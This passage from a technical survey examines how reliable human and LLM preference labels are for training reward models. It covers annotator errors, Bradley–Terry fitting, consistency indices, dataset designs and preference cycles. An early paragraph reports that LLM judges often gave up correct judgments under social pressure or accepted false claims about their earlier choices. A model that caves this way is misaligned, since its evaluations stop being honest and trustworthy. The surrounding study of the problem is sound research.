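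The written justifications suggest that people remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification referred to the content of the response the participant had originally chosen. Only 21% referred to the one that replaced it, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either.

The swap also came after the choice, so failing to notice it doesn't show that the original label was wrong. People can choose for a good reason and then forget which text they chose. Asking people to choose again is a more direct test, and the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found agreement well above chance but far from complete.

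Replacing annotators with LLM judges brings different problems. Wu asked 15 models to compare 200 pairs, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the user correctly named the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a judge that makes a single comparison faces no such pressure.

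Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between the preferred and rejected responses in a small model, and halving it in a larger model took 33%. Accuracy on the test pairs changed little, falling in the small model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

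This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model should do, although Wu presents it as corruption that the usual accuracy measure cannot detect. Reversing a random share s of the labels multiplies the log-odds of a nearly even pair by about 1 − 2s. Reversing 25% halves the log-odds but keeps their sign, so the model still picks the right response. The labels become random only at 50%. At that point, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Its scores also followed response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

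Errors did much more damage when they were concentrated on close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the largest gaps. This matters because annotators' choices are probably least stable on the pairs that are hardest to judge.

### A model of limited attention

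A label can also fail because the annotator didn't notice the difference that matters. Xing describes this with a short equation for the log-odds that people choose one response over another:

ℓ = η + β · Δ

Δ is the true difference in value, which annotators would see after considering everything relevant. β is attention, which is zero if the difference has no effect on the choice. η is a default, such as a habit of picking the response on the left or the one in a familiar format. The equation is modelled on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of taking in information. β falls as that effort increases.

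If β is the same for every pair and there is no default, attention only rescales the scores, which is harmless. Problems arise when some differences are easier to notice than others. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

Here ε is a small positive number, so every majority favours the better response. B and C might share a layout that makes C's mistake easy to spot, while A looks so different that it is harder to compare with either.

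Now fit one score per response, with C at zero and equal numbers of votes on each pair. For small ε, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to least squares on the log-odds, so the misfits at each item must cancel. This gives two equations:

2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε

The solution is r(A) = 2.67ε and r(B) = 3.33ε. The fit ranks B above A, although A is better and most people chose it over B. B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

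The reversal also happens with larger differences. With ε = 0.4, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The exact Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98 and B 1.11, so it predicts that A will beat B only 47% of the time. Counting majority wins would put A first, with two wins to B's one. Using the strengths of the preferences usually helps, but here it causes the reversal.

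The log-odds in this example sum to 5ε around the loop, so a consistency index could detect the inconsistency. Xing finds more cyclic inconsistency in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would produce, which fits this account but does not confirm it.

### Why more labels do not help

Labels reveal only the total, ℓ. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, ℓ is about 0.4, and many explanations fit equally well:

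- The response is better by 0.4, with full attention (β = 1) and no default.
- It is better by 4, but attention is only 0.1.
- It is worse by 1, with attention of 0.5, but a default of 0.9 favours it.

With a million more votes, we could measure the 0.4 more precisely, but we still couldn't rule out any of these. Xing proves more generally that for any true values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. Even without defaults, any values whose order agrees with the majorities will fit if attention can vary freely.

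An even split may therefore mean that the responses are close in quality, like two equally good summaries, or that the difference is hidden, as when one summary contains a false citation that nobody checks. A Bradley–Terry model gives the responses equal scores in both cases. Equal scores are dangerous only when the difference is hidden, because further training can then reward false citations as much as true ones.

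Reducing attention tenfold increases the number of labels needed roughly a hundredfold, even when the developer somehow knows β and there is no default. When two responses differ by 1 and the developer accepts a 5% risk of misjudging which is better, Xing's bound requires at least four labels at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1.

### What this does to indices, repair and completion

An annotator who judges only by length passes every consistency index, and so can a group that notices quality but shares a bias. Suppose responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, attention is 0.5 for every pair, and annotators favour longer responses. B is longer than A, C is longer than B, and each step in length adds 1 to the log-odds of preferring the longer response. The log-odds of preferring B to A are then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They are also 0.5 for C over B, and 1 for C over A. These preferences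 are consistent with each other, but they rank the responses in the reverse of their true order.

These log-odds are consistent because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Every index of inconsistency is therefore zero, and the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, even though it ranks the responses in the wrong order. An annotator who always mistakes "detailed" for "helpful" could produce the same data. A developer who weights annotators by their consistency would give this person more influence.

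Filling in missing comparisons spreads the error. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two comparisons would imply that people prefer C 73% of the time. That figure may correctly predict what annotators would choose, but C is not the better response.

Repairing a preference cycle by deleting a verdict may remove the only correct one, and keeping the correct one doesn't guarantee that the true order is recovered. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each pair has one verdict. A fact-checker compares A and C properly and picks A, but the other two verdicts, B over A and C over B, are mistaken. The three verdicts form a cycle. Deleting any one of them breaks it, but none of the deletions restores the true order.

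### Repeating questions and timing answers

Developers can recover part of the missing information by collecting more than a single click. The cheapest addition is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8%, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) already repeats pairs after a delay, with the order reversed, and adds pairs of identical responses to catch careless raters.

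Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15–20 repeats per annotator are enough for a reliable estimate, but this seems too few to judge individuals. If someone gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 50%, which is chance, and 90%. A hundred repeats would narrow the margin to about nine points. Small numbers of repeats are more useful for estimating the quality of the whole dataset.

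Response times may show how large the difference between two options seems to the annotator. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in value, with random fluctuations, until it reaches the threshold for one option. Large differences therefore produce fast, reliable choices. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the difference. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds an estimator on this kind of ratio. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't in general adapt to a new type of person from binary choices alone, but can if it is also given response times that follow the drift-diffusion model.

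Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, and the response time carried 0.035 bits. Even 0.035 bits per choice is very little, though it adds up over many trials.

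Xing suggests that response times could separate close pairs from hidden differences, but this seems doubtful when the annotator never notices the difference. A false citation that the annotator doesn't check adds no evidence for either response, so the drift-diffusion model predicts the same slow, evenly split choices as for a real tie. Response times also include reading time, which varies with the length of the text.

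### Changing how people are asked

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Participants compared short paths of a vehicle in a simple grid game. The vehicle lost a point for every move, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. The algorithm might assume that people prefer the path with the higher total reward, or the path with the better decisions. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from the goal can earn the higher total reward despite making worse decisions.

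The three interventions were showing people the relevant number for each path, training them to work it out, and changing only the question. The table shows whether choices moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Total reward | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then judge the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
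| Train, then judge a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Changing the question meant replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, another new question moved people significantly towards a model other than the one it targeted.

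Choices that fit the model better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained to use total reward in the original game followed the model closely, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward function from their choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the total-reward model, which can't always identify the right reward function from such comparisons.

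The researchers could check the learned rewards only because they had set the rules of the game themselves. Essays and medical advice have no known correct rewards to check against, and annotators trained to follow a mistaken criterion would make the same error consistently, which no index detects. The groups were also small. The difference between total reward and good decisions largely disappears when a model gives a single response, so these methods are more relevant to agents that carry out long tasks.

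Annotators need help to see hidden differences. A developer could show half the annotators two summaries as usual and give the other half the same summaries with every citation checked. If both groups split evenly, the summaries are probably close in quality, at least in their citations. If one summary gets 50% of the votes in the first group but 80% in the second, the difference was hidden, and the developer should not have used the original labels to train the reward model to treat the two as equally good.

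## Whether training data contain what the techniques need

A contradiction must be detected before anyone can decide whether it is an error, a matter of taste or a failed measurement. Decision analysts can detect contradictions because they ask the same expert about overlapping pairs and record how strong each preference is. Many developers of reward models collect neither overlapping comparisons from the same person nor the strength of each preference.

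### Counting the loops

An index checks a judgment against what other judgments imply about the same pair, so it needs loops in the comparison graph. Connecting n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons, and with exactly that many there is no loop. Each further comparison joins two items that already have a path between them, which closes a new loop. For a connected graph,

independent loops = comparisons − items + 1

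If the log-judgments sum to zero around these loops, they also sum to zero around every other loop. Two responses with one comparison have 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 of these loops. Four responses with all six pairs compared have 3, and nine responses with all 36 pairs compared have 28.

If an annotator's comparisons contain no loops, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, every index shows perfect consistency, because some set of scores can reproduce the answers whatever they are. An annotator who flips a coin on ten thousand pairs that share no items is therefore rated as perfectly consistent, just as a careful annotator would be.

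Comparisons within one prompt never form a loop with those of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that, under the Bradley–Terry model, such data do not determine one prompt's scores relative to another's. The effect is visible in trained reward models. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts at their median length and found that all 17 released models gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings barely differed between the halves, and for 10 of the 17 models the gap was clearly larger than the human one.

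Even a very large dataset can have no loops. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts, but no response appears in more than one pair. A developer who already has comparisons of A with B and C with D can create a loop of four responses by adding two more, A with C and B with D.

Contradictions can still show up through features that responses share. A linear reward model with 1,000 weights and 12,000 comparisons, for example, has about 11,000 more comparisons than it needs to fit those weights. If annotators prefer the longer answer on one prompt and the shorter on another, the model then fits their choices imperfectly. But this may only be because the model lacks a feature, such as whether the user asked for detail. A missing feature could not explain a loop among the same few responses.

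### Thresholds for incomplete comparisons

The random index, the benchmark in Saaty's consistency ratio, falls when comparisons are missing. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, generated a million random matrices for each size and number of gaps. They filled the gaps with the values that minimised Saaty's index and averaged the results. For n items and m missing comparisons, the averages are close to

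RI(n,m) ≈ [1 − 2m/((n−1)(n−2))] · RI(n,0)

The bracketed term is the share of independent loops that remain. A complete set of comparisons has (n−1)(n−2)/2 independent loops, and each missing comparison removes one as long as the graph stays connected. The random index therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of independent loops.

| Items | Comparisons made | Loops | Random index | Approximation |
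|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.583 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.306 | 0.295 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 1.249 | 1.249 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 0.634 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The index for four items compared without loops is slightly above zero because Ágoston and Csató keep the filled-in values between 1/9 and 9, while a chain of strong judgments can imply a ratio outside that range.

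Loop counts explain why only the adjusted ratio flagged the seventh answer in Csató and Bozóki's example of the six summer houses. The earlier answers implied that the second house was ½ × 7 × 3 × 3 = 31.5 times as good as the fourth, but the person said it was 7 times as good. The first five answers formed a chain through all six houses, the sixth closed one loop and the seventh closed another. After seven answers, the correct random index is 0.271, but the unadjusted rule uses 1.249 and so allows 4.6 times as much inconsistency.

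But any of the five judgments in that loop could be wrong, not just the seventh answer. Even the top answer on Saaty's scale, 9, would have been too low by a factor of 3.5.

The shape of the graph has a smaller effect. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* calculates that four comparisons among four items have a random index of 0.265 if they form a square and 0.317 if they form a triangle with the fourth item attached to one corner. In one of its examples, a square passes Saaty's threshold with the general value of 0.306 but fails with the correct value of 0.265.

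The same calculations show how extra loops help catch someone who answers at random. With five items, 10–11% of random matrices pass with one loop, about 5% with two, 2.5% with three and 1.2% with four, so each extra loop roughly halves the chance. These figures assume that people state how strong each preference is, on a scale with 17 values.

### When every win counts the same

Most training data record only the winner. To use an index on such data, an analyst has to give every win the same value α, such as 2. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. These choices are perfectly transitive, but the loop sum is

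ln α + ln α − ln α = ln α

Consistency would require A to be α² times as good as C, but the coding allows only α. If the annotator instead prefers C to A, the three choices form a cycle and the loop sum is 3 ln α. The index therefore shows inconsistency in both cases, and whether a triad passes depends on a number the analyst made up.

| Value of a win | Consistency ratio, transitive triad | Consistency ratio, cycle |
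|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.15 |

With α = 1.1 both triads pass Saaty's threshold of 0.1, and with α = 3 both fail. One passes and the other fails only if α is between about 1.4 and 2.8.

Choosing α well doesn't add any information. When every pair has a comparison, the geometric consistency index is a third of the average squared loop sum. A transitive triad contributes (ln α)² to that average and a cyclic one contributes nine times as much. If c is the share of triads that are cyclic, the index is

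GCI = (ln α)² · (1 + 8c) / 3

The only thing in this formula that comes from the annotator is c. A developer with binary labels can simply count the cycles.

Even then, comparing three responses doesn't always test whether the judgements are consistent. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) point out in *LFQA-HP-1M* that if B has already beaten both A and C, no answer to the remaining comparison can produce a cycle. The same is true if B has lost to both. When someone answers at random, one of these two cases occurs half the time.

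### How preference datasets are designed

Companies rarely publish the preference data they train on. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best open examples with a documented method. In the latest, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judge one pair of responses per prompt. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used, has 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts.

Other datasets serve narrower purposes. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people judge which of two responses handles private information better. For *IndoPref* (2025), native speakers of Indonesian rated five responses to each prompt and picked the best. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert usually wrote the preferred response, and the rejected ones come from several models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, with its three-day retest, kept 821 judgments from 87 people.

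| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Who judges | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 2 | 3–5 people per pair | Graded |
| MultiPref | About two pairs | 4 people per pair | Slight or clear |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 2 | 2–6 people, usually 2 | Separate marks for leaks and omissions |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2 | The user; ten users repeated some pairs | Five-point scale |
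| *IndoPref* | 5, with one picked as best | Two groups | Ratings of relevance and fluency |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | Usually 1 accepted, 2–3 rejected | Experts | None |

In all of these designs, one annotator's choices on a typical prompt do not form a loop. Picking the best of five responses gives four comparisons, but they form a star with the winner at its centre. Accepting one response and rejecting several others also produces a star.

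Several of the datasets contain repeated judgments of the same pair by different people. If every vote counts as a comparison, four votes on one pair make 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 loops, each going from A to B and back. These loops can be used to check whether people agree about A and B, but not to test transitivity, which requires a third response.

Many datasets lack even this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed pairwise comparisons, or ratings that it could reliably convert into them, and at least two independent judgments of each response. Many open datasets met only one of these conditions. One dataset the paper used had a single annotator for most comparisons.

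Votes from several annotators could in principle supply the missing strengths, because the log-odds can be calculated from the share of votes. But three votes per pair can give only log-odds of ±0.69 or ±infinity. In the earlier example with majorities of two thirds, two thirds and three quarters, the true loop sum was 0.29. Each of the three pairs would need about 700 votes before the measured loop sum was likely to be twice its standard error. No dataset in the table has close to that many votes per pair.

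Cleaning the data can also remove the disagreement that an analyst would want to measure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps only the three annotations that agree most for each pair. If three of five people slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, the two who prefer B have their annotations removed, and the released record is unanimous.

Dropping ties also removes loops. Ties make up 26% of MultiPref's annotations, and Kaufmann and colleagues leave them out of training and evaluation. If a developer had all six comparisons among four responses and dropped ties at that rate, about half of the three loops would disappear on average. Yet a tie is useful in a consistency check because it gives a preference strength of zero.

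### Loops that cannot fail

Some datasets contain many loops of comparisons that could never have revealed a contradiction. *LFQA-HP-1M* has 1.3 million preferences on about 300,000 questions, or more than four per question. Its largest source, SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. If one comment was posted later than another but has a higher score, SHP-2 records it as preferred. These preferences all follow the comments' scores, so they cannot form a cycle, even if the voters were inconsistent.

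Pairs built from ratings have the same property. In *AIR* (2025), a model scores four responses one at a time, and the developers turn the scores into pairs. All six pairs would give three loops, and the score differences around each loop sum to zero by construction. A consistency index would therefore be perfect even if the scores were random. *AIR* nevertheless recommends scoring responses individually, because this produced better models than more complex annotation methods did. Such a pipeline avoids intransitive labels, but its data can't show whether direct comparisons would have been transitive.

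Testing for contradictions therefore requires the same source to compare overlapping pairs separately. This is easy with LLM judges, which is why most of the evidence on cycle removal comes from them.

### What the annotation experiments found

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports the broadest experiments on how to collect comparisons. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 set-ups with Gemma and Llama 3 models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, which are now old and small. Existing reward models, with random errors added, provided the comparisons in place of human annotators. Sun and colleagues tested each new reward model by having it choose the best of 500 responses to a prompt.

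They first varied the quality of 40,000 labels, from 5% to 38% wrong. The Bradley–Terry model did best when fewer than 10% were wrong. With more errors, it fell behind a simple classifier that treats each response separately and learns whether it won or lost. The classifier also led at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels when the noise was held at a moderate level.

Their third test compared responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models substantially. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses are far apart in quality, and responses to different prompts are further apart on average. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and an annotator's log-odds of choosing correctly equal the difference in quality. About 67.5% of the labels are then correct. If the average quality also varies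 between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, comparing across prompts raises this to 72.5%.

Pairing responses across prompts helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. To test this case, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to a prompt and compared the middle two. Training on these same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while training on cross-prompt pairs still worked. When they compared the best of the ten with the worst, pairing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs, which developers usually have, were about as close in quality as the middle two.

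A follow-up on choosing which pairs to label, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), also found that cross-prompt comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases.

These gains may not hold with human annotators. A reward model can compare a recipe with a legal summary because it scores both on one scale, but a person may not know which is "better". The simulated annotator's scale may also be wrong. If it gives lower scores to responses to long prompts, as the models in *Poolwise* do, the new model will learn this bias from cross-prompt labels, and the bias will count as correct in the experiment.

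### Overlap or new prompts

A developer who can afford 12,000 comparisons could spend them in several ways.

| Design | Prompts | Responses | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | 12,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
| Three responses, all pairs | 4,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Four responses, all pairs | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Nine responses, all pairs | 333 | 2,997 | 9,324 |

For training, the evidence mostly favours new prompts. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models on solutions to about 11,000 maths questions and found that, at the same total size, more questions with fewer solutions each consistently worked better than the reverse. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found a related result for search models, which learn which passages answer a query. With the number of labels fixed, one correct passage for every query worked better than four for a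 quarter of the queries.

In contrast, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) suggests that adding responses matters more than adding questions for models that score the steps of a solution. However, it varied the two separately rather than under a fixed budget. Part of the effect also arose because two solutions to a question may both be right or both wrong, which leaves no pair to train on. None of these studies used human comparisons of open-ended answers.

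Counting comparisons also overstates the work that overlap requires. An annotator who compares six pairs from different prompts has to read six prompts and twelve responses, while one who compares all six pairs among four responses to the same prompt reads only that prompt and the four responses. When answers are long, most of the work is reading, so annotators could make more overlapping comparisons in a fixed number of hours than the table suggests.

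Buying more labels is not always worthwhile. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, each human comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs did improve it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) advises having annotators pick the best of a larger number of responses when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons when labels are cheap. It says that finding the best of N responses takes log₂N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs N − 1 comparisons. For eight responses, that means seven comparisons, which form no loop.

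Training benefits from every new prompt, but a modest sample is enough to estimate how often annotators contradict themselves. A developer with 12,000 comparisons could use 1,200 to compare all pairs among four responses on 200 prompts, with one annotator per prompt. The other 10,800 could each go to a new prompt, so the dataset would still cover 11,000 prompts. If 10% of the 200 prompts produced a cycle, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

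With 50 annotators, each would judge four of these sets. Someone choosing at random would avoid a cycle in a single set 37.5% of the time, but in all four sets only 2% of the time. The responses in each set should differ clearly in quality, because even a careful annotator has to guess between nearly equal ones.

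## Whether observed cycles are noise or preference

Preference cycles in a dataset are weak evidence that anyone holds cyclic preferences, because random error also produces cycles. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and an annotator judges each pair once. The annotator's preferences are transitive on average, yet the three choices form a cycle 21% of the time. If adjacent scores were two points apart instead of half a point, the figure would be 3%.

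Collecting more votes makes cycles rarer only if the responses differ in quality. When three responses are equally good, the majority between each pair is a coin toss however many people vote, so the three majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time.

An analyst can check whether observed cycles are just noise by estimating how many cycles noise alone would produce. The analyst fits a transitive model to the data, uses it to simulate many datasets with the same number of votes on each pair, and measures the inconsistency in each. If the real data are more inconsistent than nearly all the simulated datasets, the transitive model is probably wrong.

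"Transitive" has several meanings when choices are random, so what this proves depends on the model. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time.

| Assumption | How often people must prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Transitive rankings that vary between people or occasions | At least 30% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% |
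| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 77.8% |

A precisely measured rate of 65% would rule out the last two rows but would not indicate a majority cycle. A rate of 40% would indicate a majority cycle, but it could still come from people who each have a transitive ranking.

### Excess cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing ran this kind of test on 57,477 human votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena, where users supply their own prompts. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models, which gives 43 independent loops.

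In Xing's Hodge decomposition of the votes, the cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the best Bradley–Terry fit, this share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them. The p-value was 0.008, and a likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result (p = 0.007).

The excess over what noise would cause is statistically significant by the usual standard, but small. Using the best-fitting scores instead of the observed vote shares loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after subtracting the loss expected from noise. For two evenly matched models, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to misjudging the vote share by about two percentage points.

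The result also depends on how Xing treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant at all if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Changing the minimum number of votes per pair gives a p-value of 0.046 at 50 votes and 0.008 at 200. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, and absent for mathematics prompts. These subsets were too small for a reliable test, and even the coding result had a p-value of 0.088.

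Xing warns that pooling votes over prompts and people can itself create cycles. Suppose users rank three models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on writing and C, A, B on mathematics. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, pooled majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though nobody has cyclic preferences about any prompt. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could represent all three rankings exactly. The Arena result is therefore evidence against giving each language model a single score, as a leaderboard does, but much weaker evidence against giving each response to a prompt a single score.

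Differences between annotators can have a similar effect. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing also analysed, the most sensitive participant's log-odds rose six times as fast with the true difference as the least sensitive participant's. For a difference of one step, the first would choose correctly 94% of the time and the second 61%. If people like the first compare A with B and B with C, each pair one step apart, and people like the second compare A with C, the pooled rates are 94%, 94% and 71%. These rates violate even moderate stochastic transitivity, although everyone agrees on the order.

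### Testing for a ranking instead of for cycles

In *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, Luo and Liu (2026) start from the assumption that the winners are random and look for more order than chance would produce. This reverses Xing's approach, which starts from a transitive model and looks for more cycles than that model would produce.

The test gives each compared pair a margin between −1 and 1, the difference between the two sides' shares of the votes. It then measures the share of the total squared margin that score differences can explain. For comparison, it keeps the size of every margin, sets each direction by a fair coin flip, and records how often score differences explain at least as large a share as they do in the real data.

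One transitive triad proves little. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, scores explain 8/9 of the squared margins. But six of the eight possible outcomes are transitive and give the same figure, so the p-value is 0.75. It takes 11 such triads, all sharing one item, to get it below 0.05.

In Chatbot Arena data, the test found a clear ranking among eight models based on LLaMA. Scores explained 79.8% of the squared margins, against an average of 26.4% for random directions, and none of 199,999 random draws explained as much. This doesn't conflict with Xing's result, since a dataset can have a strong ranking and still contain more cycles than noise would produce. The test doesn't show whether the remaining 20.2% is noise, cycles or differences between languages.

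Another comparison shows how much the result depends on pooling votes across languages. Users preferred one Pythia-based model to another in 109 of 164 votes, a significant lead under the Bradley–Terry model. Luo and Liu treated each of the nine languages as a separate comparison and found no significant order (p = 0.27 before correcting for multiple tests). When every language counted equally, a single score difference explained only 7% of the squared margins, because users of different languages favoured different models. Two models can't form a preference cycle, so intransitive preferences can't explain this misfit. With only seven usable margins, the test had little chance of finding a ranking, so the high p-value doesn't show that none exists.

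Their simulations also point to a weakness in tests that, like Xing's, treat votes as independent. With nine votes per pair and a correlation of 0.10 between votes on the same pair, a Bradley–Terry test gave false alarms 59% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Xing's pairs have about 200 votes each, so much smaller correlations matter. By the same variance formula, an average correlation of about 0.003 could account for the whole excess in the likelihood-ratio statistic. Correlations of that size could arise if some users voted repeatedly or submitted similar prompts.

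### Violations without a noise test

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked seven sets of comparisons between generative models, five of them from Chatbot Arena. All seven violated strong stochastic transitivity, and four contained majority cycles. In the Arena data on questions about images, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

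These violations appear in the observed win rates, and Gharat and colleagues do not compare them with what noise would produce. The cycle among the Arena's image generators has win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%. A rate of 52% needs about 2,500 votes to be two standard errors from an even split, and a rate of 51% needs about 10,000.

Noise produces violations of strong stochastic transitivity even more easily. If B and C are equally good, A's true win rates against them are identical, and any difference between the observed rates is due to chance. About half of such triads will appear to violate the condition.

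In every dataset, one model beat all the others. Any real cycles were therefore among the remaining models and would not affect the choice of the best one.

### What LLM judges' cycles show

LLM judges are easier to study because a researcher can ask for every comparison on the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to judge answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, showing them each pair in both orders. Jahan and colleagues tested three other judges on long answers to questions.

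| Judge | Answers compared | Non-transitive triads | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | From three models of clearly different quality | 4.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | From three similar models | 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | From three models of clearly different quality | 21.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | From three similar models | 20.9% | Xu and colleagues |
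| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles was close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles rose as the answers became more alike, as expected if noise were the cause. But in some of its cycles all three preferences stayed the same after the swap, so position bias can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close in quality.

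Simple carelessness does not easily explain two of their other findings. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties increased both the position bias and the number of cycles.

The cycles disappeared when preferences were averaged over all instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences among 20 models contained no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible triads, and they departed only mildly from the Bradley–Terry model. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. The model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's answers would beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, and the observed figure was 72%. Cycles that disappear on averaging could come from random errors or from criteria that change between instructions, but not from a general preference for one circular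 order.

Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates without a noise benchmark, but their accuracy figures allow a rough one. The three judges agreed with human preferences on 68–69% of pairs. If a judge ranks each pair correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, a triad forms a cycle with probability p(1 − p), or about 21% here. All three judges produced fewer cycles than that, so their disagreements with people must be partly systematic.

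These judges date from 2023 to 2025, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones. The cycle incidence rates for newer judges on RewardBench 2 are not directly comparable, because they are calculated over prompts with four responses.

### Structured cycles on questions with right answers

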